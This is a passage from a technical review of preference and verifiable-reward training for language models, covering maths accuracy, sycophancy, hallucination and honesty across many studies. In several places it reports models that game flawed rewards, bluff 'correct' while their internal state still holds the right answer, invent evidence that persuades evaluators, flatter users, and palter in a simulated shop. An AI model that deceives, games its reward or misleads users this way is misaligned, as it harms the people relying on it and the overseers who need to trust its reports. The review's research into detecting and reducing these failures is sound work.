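Generating responses also needs its own hardware. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 32 GPUs and used another 8 to generate responses, or 16 when they mixed maths with chat. GRPO needs more memory for each update than online DPO because it trains on the whole group of responses instead of two. Training on more responses brought little benefit. GRPO did no better with more than eight responses per prompt, and DPO did no better when it trained on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response.

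Under both algorithms, online maths training also made the model much more certain of each next token, so its responses probably became less varied. That could increase the number of groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

RLVR on maths differs from preference training on chat in both its prompts and its reward, so comparing them directly can't show which matters. *Where and What to Reward?* varies the prompts and the reward separately. Most of its runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no chat training, and use each of 5,000 prompts 15 times. The prompts are competition maths problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), chat requests, or an equal mix of two of these.

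The reward comes either from a verifier or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that is not given an answer key. All runs use PPO with one response per prompt and no KL penalty. A second model predicts the reward, and this prediction replaces the group average.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–26 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
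| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Maths and chat | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Maths and chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

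Chat training improved MATH500 accuracy almost as much as RLVR on maths did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned maths or statistics. Better formatting can't explain the gain, because correct answers in the wrong format were rare throughout, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0% after chat training. RLVR had a small advantage on AIME, the hardest of these maths tests.

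The benefit was much weaker in the other direction. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, no model trained only with a verifier won more than about 35% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while the chat-trained model won 61.2%. Scores were lower with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, but the chat-trained model was still clearly ahead. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same pattern.

On the mixed prompts, replacing the reward model with a verifier for the maths half raised MATH500 accuracy from 78.6% to 81.0% and lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 54.0% to 46.5%. The accuracy gain may be chance, because a second run with the reward model on both halves scored 80.6%. The drop in win rate seems less likely to be chance, since the two runs without the verifier scored 52.5% and 54.0%. But the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's, and a different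 divisor might have given a different balance between maths and chat. Known answers added little here, mainly because chat training hadn't damaged maths.

The order of training mattered much less for maths than Lanchantin and colleagues found. RLVR on maths followed by chat training gave 83.2% on MATH500, the highest score in the study, and a 48.8% AlpacaEval win rate. The reverse order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. Training on maths after chat lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by nine points, though the Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80. Training on web questions after chat barely lowered the AlpacaEval score, which ended at 60.4%. All these models trained for twice as long as the mixed ones, so their higher maths scores don't show that training in stages is better than mixing.

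### Why chat training harmed maths in only one of the studies

Starting from an instruction-tuned model may help explain the 12-point drop that Lanchantin and colleagues found after chat-only training, but it is not enough to cause such a drop by itself. A base model may have abilities that it uses unreliably, so almost any sensible reward could bring them out. Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained it to use its abilities more reliably, so further training could improve it less and harm it more. However, when *Where and What to Reward?* repeated chat training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is also instruction-tuned, MATH500 accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.2%.

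The reward model is a more plausible explanation. Training on maths prompts with the Skywork model's scores worked nearly as well as training with an answer key, so those scores must partly track correctness in maths. Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B, which has a bias toward long responses. If its scores also track sound reasoning less well than Skywork's, optimising them could have made reasoning worse.

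A third study, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025), used the same instruction-tuned Llama model as Lanchantin and colleagues, chat prompts from the same source, and an earlier Skywork reward model. It mainly compared models that write out their reasoning before answering with models that answer directly. The results below are for the second group. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 responses written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

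| Stage | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 28.8% |
| After fine-tuning and chat-only DPO | 36.2% |
| After fine-tuning and chat-only PPO | 40.6% |
| After fine-tuning and chat-only GRPO | 50.6% |

Chat training raised maths accuracy with all three algorithms, and GRPO took it above the original level. This only weakly supports the reward-model explanation, because fine-tuning had already lowered accuracy by 16 points, and chat training may mostly have restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. DPO, the only method that used responses generated before training started, recovered the least, which is further evidence that fresh responses help.

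The amount of training could matter too, because longer training gives a model more chances to exploit the reward model's errors. Lanchantin and colleagues made 1,500 updates in their chat-only run, compared with 120 in the GRPO run and about 240 in *Where and What to Reward?*. Batch sizes differed, so these counts are only a rough measure of the amount of training.

The most informative test would repeat the chat-only run by Lanchantin and colleagues with only the reward model changed, and measure maths accuracy throughout. If accuracy did not fall with the Skywork model, the reward model would be the main cause. If accuracy rose at first and then fell with both reward models, the length of training would be the more likely cause. Training Qwen3-4B-Base against Athene-RM-8B would then show whether a base model is harder to damage. In each test, researchers would also need to distinguish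 reasoning errors from correct answers in an unexpected format.

A developer can also test the reward model without any training, by having the starting model write several solutions to each of a set of maths problems and checking whether the reward model scores the correct ones higher. If it doesn't, chat training against that reward model is more likely to make the model worse at maths, and adding maths pairs with checked answers is more useful.

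Good maths results don't guarantee that a model has kept its factual knowledge. In Bhaskar and colleagues' GRPO run, maths accuracy recovered completely, but accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects, fell from 36.4% in the original model to 31.1% after fine-tuning and rose only to 31.8% after chat training.

The same researchers also trained a fine-tuned version of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a mixture of chat and maths. Chat training used the reward model, maths training used answer keys, and the mixed run alternated between chat and maths batches.

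| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 13.0% | 26.8% |
| Chat only | 18.8% | 46.7% |
| Maths only | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| Alternating batches | 21.4% | 36.6% |

The mixture kept the whole maths gain and about half of the chat gain. Every run had 120 updates, so the mixed model had half as many chat updates as the chat-only model, which could explain its lower win rate.

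### Ranking by correctness first

In these mixtures, each prompt has one kind of reward, either for correctness or for preference. A cover letter that contains a sum needs both, because the total can be wrong and the tone can be poor. The two scores can be added, but a large enough difference in preference can then outweigh an error.

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, use preference only to order responses that are equally correct. Their method ranks every correct response in a group above every incorrect one, then uses the preference score to rank within each set. With G responses, the one in position n has an advantage of

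2 − 4(n − 1)/(G − 1)

In a group of five letters, the advantages are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If two letters have the right total, the better written one gets 2 and the other gets 1, however polished the three letters with wrong totals are.

On questions that the model usually gets wrong, the method can still make highly rated wrong responses more common. If only one of eight responses is correct, the best-rated wrong response ranks second and gets an advantage of 1.43, so the update raises its probability. GRPO would give it −0.35. If all eight are wrong, the best-rated one gets the maximum advantage of 2. A simple safeguard would be to leave out groups with no correct response and set any positive advantage for a wrong response to zero, but the paper doesn't test this.

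Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and averaged its accuracy over seven tests. The preference score came from a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution, so the experiment did not set correctness against chat style.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 37.4% |
| 20% correctness, 80% preference, GRPO | 36.0% |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 37.5% |
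| 80% correctness, 20% preference, GRPO | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

The paper attributes the gain to the strict priority of correctness, but its own analysis casts doubt on this. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so putting 80% of the weight on correctness also ranks every right response above every wrong one. The remaining 2.6 points must come from something else, such as the even spacing of the advantages, or chance, since each maths result comes from a single run.

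Correctness-first ranking limited the damage from longer training. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, accuracy fell by 1.6 points with equally weighted scores and by 0.5 points with G3PO. Both models learned to get higher preference scores by writing much longer solutions. G3PO also depends heavily on the checker, because a correct response that the checker wrongly rejects ranks below every response it accepts, whatever the preference scores.

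### Checking claims before scoring a response

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) scores chat responses, which rarely have an answer key, by adding the results of separate checks to the score from an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM, with equal weights. A language model selects the checks each request needs. The factual check finds the claims on which two responses differ, looks for evidence about them and scores each response. Another check writes and runs a short program to test requirements such as a word limit.

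On the chat part of RM-Bench, ArmoRM alone ranked 34.6% of the truth-against-style pairs correctly. Adding checks by GPT-4o mini raised this to 60.2%, and adding checks by the much smaller Llama 3 8B raised it to 53.5%. Accuracy was slightly lower when the checks used a search engine instead of the checking model's own knowledge, perhaps because some search results were irrelevant. The Skywork reward model that preserved maths ability in Bhaskar and colleagues' work ranked only 31.8% of these pairs correctly, so a reward model can be good enough to preserve maths ability and still favour polished factual errors in chat.

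Peng and colleagues then used the system to make fixed pairs for DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair. Llama 3 8B did the fact-checking.

| Training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 39.5 |
| Pairs chosen by ArmoRM alone | 51.6 | 44.4 |
| Pairs chosen by ArmoRM and the checks | 55.3 | 48.5 |

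Training on preference scores alone reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, by about three points, and adding correctness checks more than reversed the loss. When the responses came from other models, the checks again improved TriviaQA accuracy but slightly lowered TruthfulQA. These results are direct evidence that correctness checks can protect factual accuracy during chat training without a separate set of maths or factual pairs, although the checker can make the same factual mistakes as the model.

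### Choosing which answers to check

Expert checks are too slow to use on every response, so a developer may have to correct a judge with a small number of known answers and then train against the corrected judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which responses to send to the expert. Sampling them from the current model can miss falsehoods that are rare now and that the judge overrates, and training would then make those falsehoods common.

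Their theory assumes that training reaches the best policy under the standard objective. Let k stand for optimisation pressure, as in the analysis of sycophancy. The loss from training against the corrected judge instead of the true reward is then at most

(k/2) × C × V

V is the variance of the judge's remaining error over the responses chosen for checking. C is the largest ratio between the probability a response could reach after training and its chance of being chosen. If training could raise a falsehood to 40% of responses and it has a 1% chance of being chosen, C is at least 40.

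The method, envelope sampling, makes the worst case of C as small as possible. It starts from a model already trained against the uncorrected judge, because that model produces the responses that the judge overrates. It then shifts some of the checking toward that model's rarer responses. A response with probability s under that model is chosen in proportion to

s / (s + (1 − s) × e^(−kσ))

where σ is the size of the judge's error that the method allows for. Suppose kσ is 2 and there are only two possible responses, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The method then spends 69% of the checks on the common response and 31% on the rare one. The derivation assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which a developer usually can't verify.

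Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions in which the user states a wrong answer. The starting model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. Optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement would raise this to 37.7%. Checking 256 samples from the starting model would still leave the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were already correct. Checking 256 samples chosen by envelope sampling would lower it to 2.1%.

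The test is artificial. It covers 58 questions with two possible answers each, and the researchers calculated the result of training instead of training a model. Each check corrected the judge only on the answer being checked, so the test doesn't show whether checking some answers would correct the judge on others.

In their other experiment, the researchers used DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge tended to overrate notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Before training, the researchers had a language model revise the judge's instructions using eight notes with reference scores, which GPT-5.6 Terra supplied in place of doctors. When the eight notes came from the starting model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after training.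 When envelope sampling chose the eight notes, the share fell to 1.0%.

The same idea could improve anchoring. A developer could run preference training once as a trial, look for falsehoods that became more common, and use those as the rejected responses in verifiable pairs, instead of mistakes the model made before the trial.

### When fixed pairs are the better choice

Fixed pairs are most useful when checking is slow or expensive. Each run in *Where and What to Reward?* generated about 61,000 responses. Checking that many is feasible for a program marking maths answers but not for a doctor reviewing medical notes. A developer pays for each fixed pair once and can reuse it in later training runs.

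Added pairs also work for questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, where RLVR has no difference in reward to learn from. If the model always gets a question wrong, a verified solution can serve as the preferred response. If it always gets the question right, a plausible falsehood from another source can serve as the rejected response, so training can strengthen the right answer before any drift occurs, but that falsehood may not be the mistake the model would eventually make.

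Fixed pairs are also preferable when a model can fool the checker. Online training can quickly exploit a flaw in the reward. When Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward for any response containing the word "absolutely", the share of responses with the word rose from 3% to 95% within 100 updates. With fixed pairs, a model can still learn a bias in the labels, but it can't get new errors past the checker during training, and the developer can inspect every pair beforehand.

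Fresh responses are worth generating when a fast and reliable checker exists and the model gets a question right only some of the time. DPO can use fresh responses too, so a developer can keep training on pairs. A mixture of chat and checked pairs would probably need fresh responses every 5 or 10 steps, because Lanchantin and colleagues found that chat training was less stable than maths training at longer intervals.

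## Whether truthfulness carries over to questions without an answer key

Training on checked answers can make a model more truthful on new topics if the questions keep the same form. When the form changes, the benefit often shrinks and sometimes reverses. Pairs with known answers need to improve truthfulness well beyond their own kind of question, because a reward can follow one rule for arithmetic and another for chat, and because the cause of a drift away from truthfulness can be spread thinly through the data. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen Olmo 3 pairs to reproduce the full rise in sycophancy, so a developer could randomly delete more than 70% of that data set without reducing sycophancy. There is no small group of bad pairs to correct, so the known-answer pairs have to work on prompts that nobody has checked.

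### Claims with known labels and a user's opinion

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of whether truthfulness carries over to questions without an answer key. They tried to teach Google's Flan-PaLM models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, but the labels came from an answer key.

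The answer key came from 17 public data sets for language tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases. If a data set labels "this movie is great" as positive, the claim that the sentence is positive is true and the claim that it is not positive is false. Each prompt introduced a user, such as a 69-year-old professor of linguistics, who was randomly assigned to agree or disagree with the claim. The model had to answer "agree" or "disagree" according to the label.

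Before training, Wei and colleagues tested each model on 100,000 of these claims without the user's opinion and dropped every claim that the model got wrong. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct answers look random, and it may learn to guess whenever a user states a view. On a test of false sums, a 62-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly accurate with the filter and behaved erratically without it.

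That test used 2,500 absurd statements such as "1 + 1 = 956446". When the prompt gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the user was a mathematics professor who agreed with the statement, the models tended to agree too. After the fine-tuning, which included no maths, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums whatever the user's opinion. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, accepted all of them.

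The other test used questions with no agreed answer, about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. The share of answers that matched the user's view fell by 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points. In the smallest model it fell by 8.8 points, about a third of the 26 points that instruction tuning had added. When the prompt left out the user's biography, the models answered much as they had before the fine-tuning. The training therefore changed how they responded to a stated view rather than which views they favoured.

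The models did generalise, but to a narrower rule than truthfulness. A model could do well on both tests by ignoring what users say about themselves. Every sum was false, so a model could also get a perfect score on the sums by rejecting all of them. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them. Similar prompt formats also helped. Sycophancy fell most on the sums and the language-processing questions, which closely resembled the training prompts, and less on the politics and philosophy questions, which looked different.

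Improving on the opinion questions, the more distant test, also took more of the checked data. The larger models already did much better on false sums when only 16% of the mixture was checked data and the rest was ordinary instruction data. On the opinion questions, the biggest improvements came when the share of checked data rose above two thirds. Sycophancy on those questions began to slowly rise again after about 1,000 training steps.

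### New questions of the same kind

Later attempts to use the method have had very different results, even on questions similar to the training data. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) applied it to SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths. On held-out questions of the same kind, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 24% to 1%.

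*BrokenMath* (2025) applied the same idea to false mathematical statements that a user presents as true. After fine-tuning on 13,000 examples, 90% of them aimed at reducing sycophancy, Qwen3-4B still went along with the false statement 50.9% of the time, down from 55.5%.

The difference probably depends on whether the model can recognise the falsehood. A small model may have learned that a common myth is false, but finding the flaw in a competition problem takes correct reasoning. Wei and colleagues' filter is consistent with this explanation, since their training worked only on claims that the model could already judge.

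### New topics

Gu and colleagues tested Mask-DPO, the sentence-level version of DPO, on questions that had the same form as the training questions but covered topics absent from the training data. The share of correct sentences still rose from 49.2% to 77.5%.

To see how far the effect reaches, the researchers sorted the training topics by distance from the test topics, measured in the model's own internal representations, and trained on one half at a time. Training on the nearer half gave a score of 73.4%, and training on the farther half gave 68.9%. The farther half still produced about four fifths of the nearer half's gain. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the gap between the halves fell below one point, about the same as the gap between two random halves.

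Covering more topics also helped. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. A developer who can check only a fixed number of answers should therefore spread them over many topics.

Gu and colleagues believe that the training reorganised the model's knowledge instead of just making good answers more common. As evidence, they generated up to 256 answers to each question and kept the most accurate one. With 256 answers, the trained model still scored higher than the original, 94.1% to 81.0%, but the gap was 13 points, down from 23 with one answer (70.7% to 47.8%). The best of 16 answers from the original model scored 73.4%, more than a single answer from the trained model. The original model could already write answers that accurate, and the training may mostly have made them more likely.

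All these scores come from the model used to choose the training pairs, and the gain is much smaller with FActScore as the grader. On the same test, that score rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. Correct facts per answer hardly changed (5.95 before, 5.90 after), while wrong facts fell from 21.3 to 18.6. On biographies, the score rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the answers contained fewer correct facts as well as fewer wrong ones. This suggests that the model learned to leave out doubtful claims. Doing so is useful on any topic, but mainly in long answers, because short ones contain few claims that could be left out.

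### New formats

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested the effect of changing the form of the question. They used DPO and four related methods to train two Llama chat models, each on about 2,700 pairs of biographies ranked by FActScore. They then tested the models on biographies, open-ended explanations, questions with a false premise and questions with short factual answers.

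To improve transfer, they also built "atomic preferences". They split the biographies into single facts and asked the model several times whether each was true. If its answers disagreed, they paired a correct judgement with an incorrect one. For comparison, they made similar pairs from trivia questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. The first two rows give FActScore and the others give accuracy, all in per cent.

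| Test | Before training | Biography pairs only | Trivia pairs added | Atomic pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.4 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Open-ended explanations | 69.1 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| False premises | 82.9 | 56.0 | 50.2 | 67.3 |
| Short answers | 74.3 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 77.3 |

Training on biography pairs improved the other kind of long answer, but it made short answers less accurate and lowered accuracy on false premises by 27 points. The maximum drop of 8.47 points that Yuan and colleagues report is an average over all four tests. The other Llama model got better at spotting false premises, from 23.0% to 36.2%, so even the direction of the change is hard to predict.

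Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. Training might have hardly changed the model's behaviour outside biographies (under-alignment), or the model might have learned something irrelevant from the biographies, such as vague phrasing, and applied it elsewhere (over-alignment). To decide between them, they took each response from a trained model and gave the text before each token to the original model. They counted a token as shifted if the original model ranked it lower than the trained model did. Shifted tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as in open-ended explanations. The researchers took this as evidence of under-alignment.

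That conclusion fits the explanations, where scores changed little, but not the questions with false premises, which the token test left out. Accuracy on those questions fell by 27 points, so behaviour must have changed substantially. Counting tokens may also miss important changes, because the first few words of an answer can determine whether it accepts the premise.

The added pairs helped most on tests that resembled them. Trivia pairs improved short answers but not responses to false premises. Atomic pairs, which ask whether a statement is true, improved both. With some of the other training methods, atomic pairs raised accuracy on the false-premise test above 90%. But every question in that test has a false premise, so a model that objected to every question would get full marks. As with the false sums, the test can't distinguish better judgement from a habit of disagreeing. A fair version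 would include an equal number of questions with true premises.

Some results are more encouraging. Training with F-DPO on chat responses also improved multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reduced factual sycophancy by removing a small share of a model's weights, and the reduction held across six changes in the type of question or pressure. Sycophancy in different formats may therefore depend partly on the same weights, in which case training could affect all the formats at once. The models still gave in most often when the user backed the false claim with an argument, as a misinformed user in a real conversation might.

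### From maths and code to honesty

Training a model only on maths problems with answer keys can make it less honest, although developers would like it to make the model more honest in general, because these problems are the easiest checked data to obtain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition problems with a reward for correct answers. Afterwards the models almost stopped admitting that a question had no answer. On unanswerable maths problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% before training and 8% after.

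The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, usually by deleting a key fact or making it vague, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares the two kinds of training on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions outside maths, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | "I don't know" after ordinary maths training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
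| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |

Transfer from maths to general questions looks very strong. A small minority of the data was enough to produce it, though a share of 1% had little effect. Accuracy on solvable maths usually fell by a few points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but a model that refused everything except solvable maths problems would have done just as well, because "I don't know" was the right reply to every SelfAware question and the answerable questions in the study were all maths. The training prompts also spelled out the exact phrase to use. Testing the same models on ordinary factual questions would show how much of the gain comes from judging whether they know the answer.

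Training on maths problems with verified answers can teach sycophancy. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a small Gemma model learned from problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the response praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the steps. Every response was true, but the trained model also agreed with users who were wrong. Wei and colleagues avoided this by making the user's opinion random, so that it didn't predict the answer. In verifiable pairs that include a user's opinion, the opinion should be random too.

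Most maths data contains no user opinion, so training on it doesn't reward a model for ignoring one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of several open models. The table shows scores just before and after the RLVR stage, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Olmo 3 before | Olmo 3 after | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after |
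|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Training with verifiable rewards did not clearly improve results on any of the tests. Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose by nearly 12 points, a larger change than any reduction Wei and colleagues achieved on the same kind of question. The verifiable rewards may not have caused this increase, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also included chat prompts with responses scored by a judge model.

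Yang and colleagues also found that most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training began. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Pairs that only prevent further drift would leave all of this existing sycophancy in place.

Some evidence favours reasoning training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which optimisation for reasoning was associated with stronger resistance to sycophancy. It also warns that the rate at which a model changes its answers reflects both how strongly the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Maths training could make a model surer of its maths answers, and so less likely to abandon them, without making it any less deferential on other subjects.

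Whether checkable rewards encourage honesty also depends on what they pay for answers that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a program had a bug. A model could reply "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, or reply "correct", which no test can prove. The reward paid a fixed amount b for "correct" and r for a confirmed failure. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b, while an honest attempt pays p × r on average, where p is the chance that the model's example works. Honesty should survive if

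p × r / b > 1

One of their models started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Their experiments also covered logic puzzles and school maths. Most runs well below the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, and no run above it did.

Raising r much further, until p × r was three times b, caused two code models to label only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. The reward for finding bugs had made them more likely to answer "buggy" for every program. The models carried over the verdict from one program to another, rather than an ability to tell which verdict was true. In the logic task, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had started bluffing. The model therefore still had the information but had stopped reporting it, so more factual knowledge wouldn't fix the failure.

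### Questions with no agreed answer

Political and philosophical questions have no answer key, so truthfulness on them can't mean matching one. A developer can still check whether the model adjusts its answer to the user and whether training on facts has pushed its opinions in some direction.

The reductions that Wei and colleagues found on such questions have not replicated reliably. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used their method as a baseline on Gemma-2 models. A model that ignores the user would be expected to side with them on 50% of the questions. After training, one model sided with the user on about 49% of the questions on politics and language processing, but on 80% of the philosophy questions. Another sided with the user on 75% of the political questions and 99% of the rest.

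Training models to be sycophantic has also had little effect beyond the topics used in training. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned several models to agree with users on politics and language processing, then tested them on tasks that included TruthfulQA and deception. Their scores for misaligned behaviour rose by less than five points. Training a model not to flatter users on such topics may do equally little to make it truthful elsewhere.

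Factual training can also change which opinions a model favors. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only on true and false statements, so their data consisted almost entirely of verifiable pairs. They used four data sets and three sizes of the open model Pythia, and removed the few political items they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements had the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data set, and the gap was usually larger for larger models.

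The cause of the political lean is unknown. A simple model based on short runs of words showed a similar lean on only one of the four data sets, so wording doesn't explain most of it. Some political statements include factual claims, which a reward for truth could properly favour, but that doesn't easily explain why the lean was strong on labour unions and reversed on the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues studied only reward models, so a policy trained against them might behave differently. Still, a developer who adds factual pairs should compare the model's answers to contested questions before and after training.

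Besides rerunning the earlier method, Mytsyk and colleagues tested a reward for honesty that needs no answer key. It is based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys. The model answers each question 64 times, each time also predicting what share of the other responses will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than predicted. If 60% of the responses are "true" and the prediction was 40% every time, each "true" scores log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, before a separate score for the accuracy of the prediction is added. On the true-or-false questions, this reward cut the share of answers that changed under user pressure from 23% to 4%.

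The rule doesn't use the correct answer, so a developer could also apply it to contested questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. But it rewards a model for giving the answer it would give without pressure, so the training would not correct a misconception that the model repeats consistently.

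## Faults that a correct answer can hide

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives an honest explanation and an invented one the same score if both reach the same answer. Preference pairs built with such a verifier can therefore reward responses that are faulty everywhere except in the answer.

### Faulty steps and invented support

Suppose two responses add up a theatre's ticket sales of 48, 76 and 19. The first gives 48 + 76 = 134 and then 134 + 19 = 143. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the total is right. The second gives 48 + 76 = 124 and then 124 + 19 = 133, so only its last step is wrong. An answer key makes the first response the winner, so the pair teaches the model two false sums. A program that recomputed each line would reject both responses.

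Reasoning in prose is harder to check. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewarding a model's reasoning directly took a lot of computation and brought diminishing returns. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer, so it can at least express doubt about the steps.

A correct answer can also come with invented evidence. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models tended to make up evidence for whichever answer they chose, both before and after preference training. Each question had two options, so a random choice would be right half the time. If responses were graded only against an answer key, those correct answers would pass despite their invented evidence.

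A program could search the source text for each quotation, but that would catch only the invented ones. In one example, the trained model argued that the Belphins, who are robots in the story, were an alien race. It quoted real passages out of context, and the evaluator found the evidence convincing.

### Training on correctness alone

Wen and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment that rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. They rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Human evaluators then judged responses to 160 of the original 250 questions.

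When training rewarded correctness instead of apparent quality, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval and the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted both grew much less than they had with the original rewards, so rewarding correctness had fewer side effects.

But the training did not teach the question-answering model to explain its answers well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which the study counted as disapproval. This helps explain how approval could fall while the answers improved. On the programming task, however, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. One likely reason is that the tests check the whole program, whereas the answer key checks only the choice between two options, not the argument for it.

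The explanations may also have been weak because the model often had no evidence to cite. According to the code review by Chandna and colleagues, the question-answering model in the main experiment saw only the beginning of each story, and that may have been true here too.

### True statements that mislead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, study responses that show indifference to truth, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit. They measure four kinds:

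- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent language with no substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- **Paltering** uses true statements to create a false impression, such as citing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "may help in some cases".
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

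Their main test, Marketplace, simulates an online shop. The assistant sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They also used BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommend products. A judge model, o3-mini, checked each response for each kind of bullshit.

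| Kind | Increase in Marketplace | Increase in BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% |

All four kinds increased, but much more in the shop scenario than in the others. Paltering also became more harmful. On the study's scale, the estimated loss to a customer from a response containing paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

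In one case, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant recommended the cheapest model that had one, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement". It correctly described that model as the cheapest, corded and bagless, but didn't mention that the table didn't specify the filter type.

The researchers also measured indifference to truth without judging the wording. They asked the model whether a product had a feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. The Bullshit Index is

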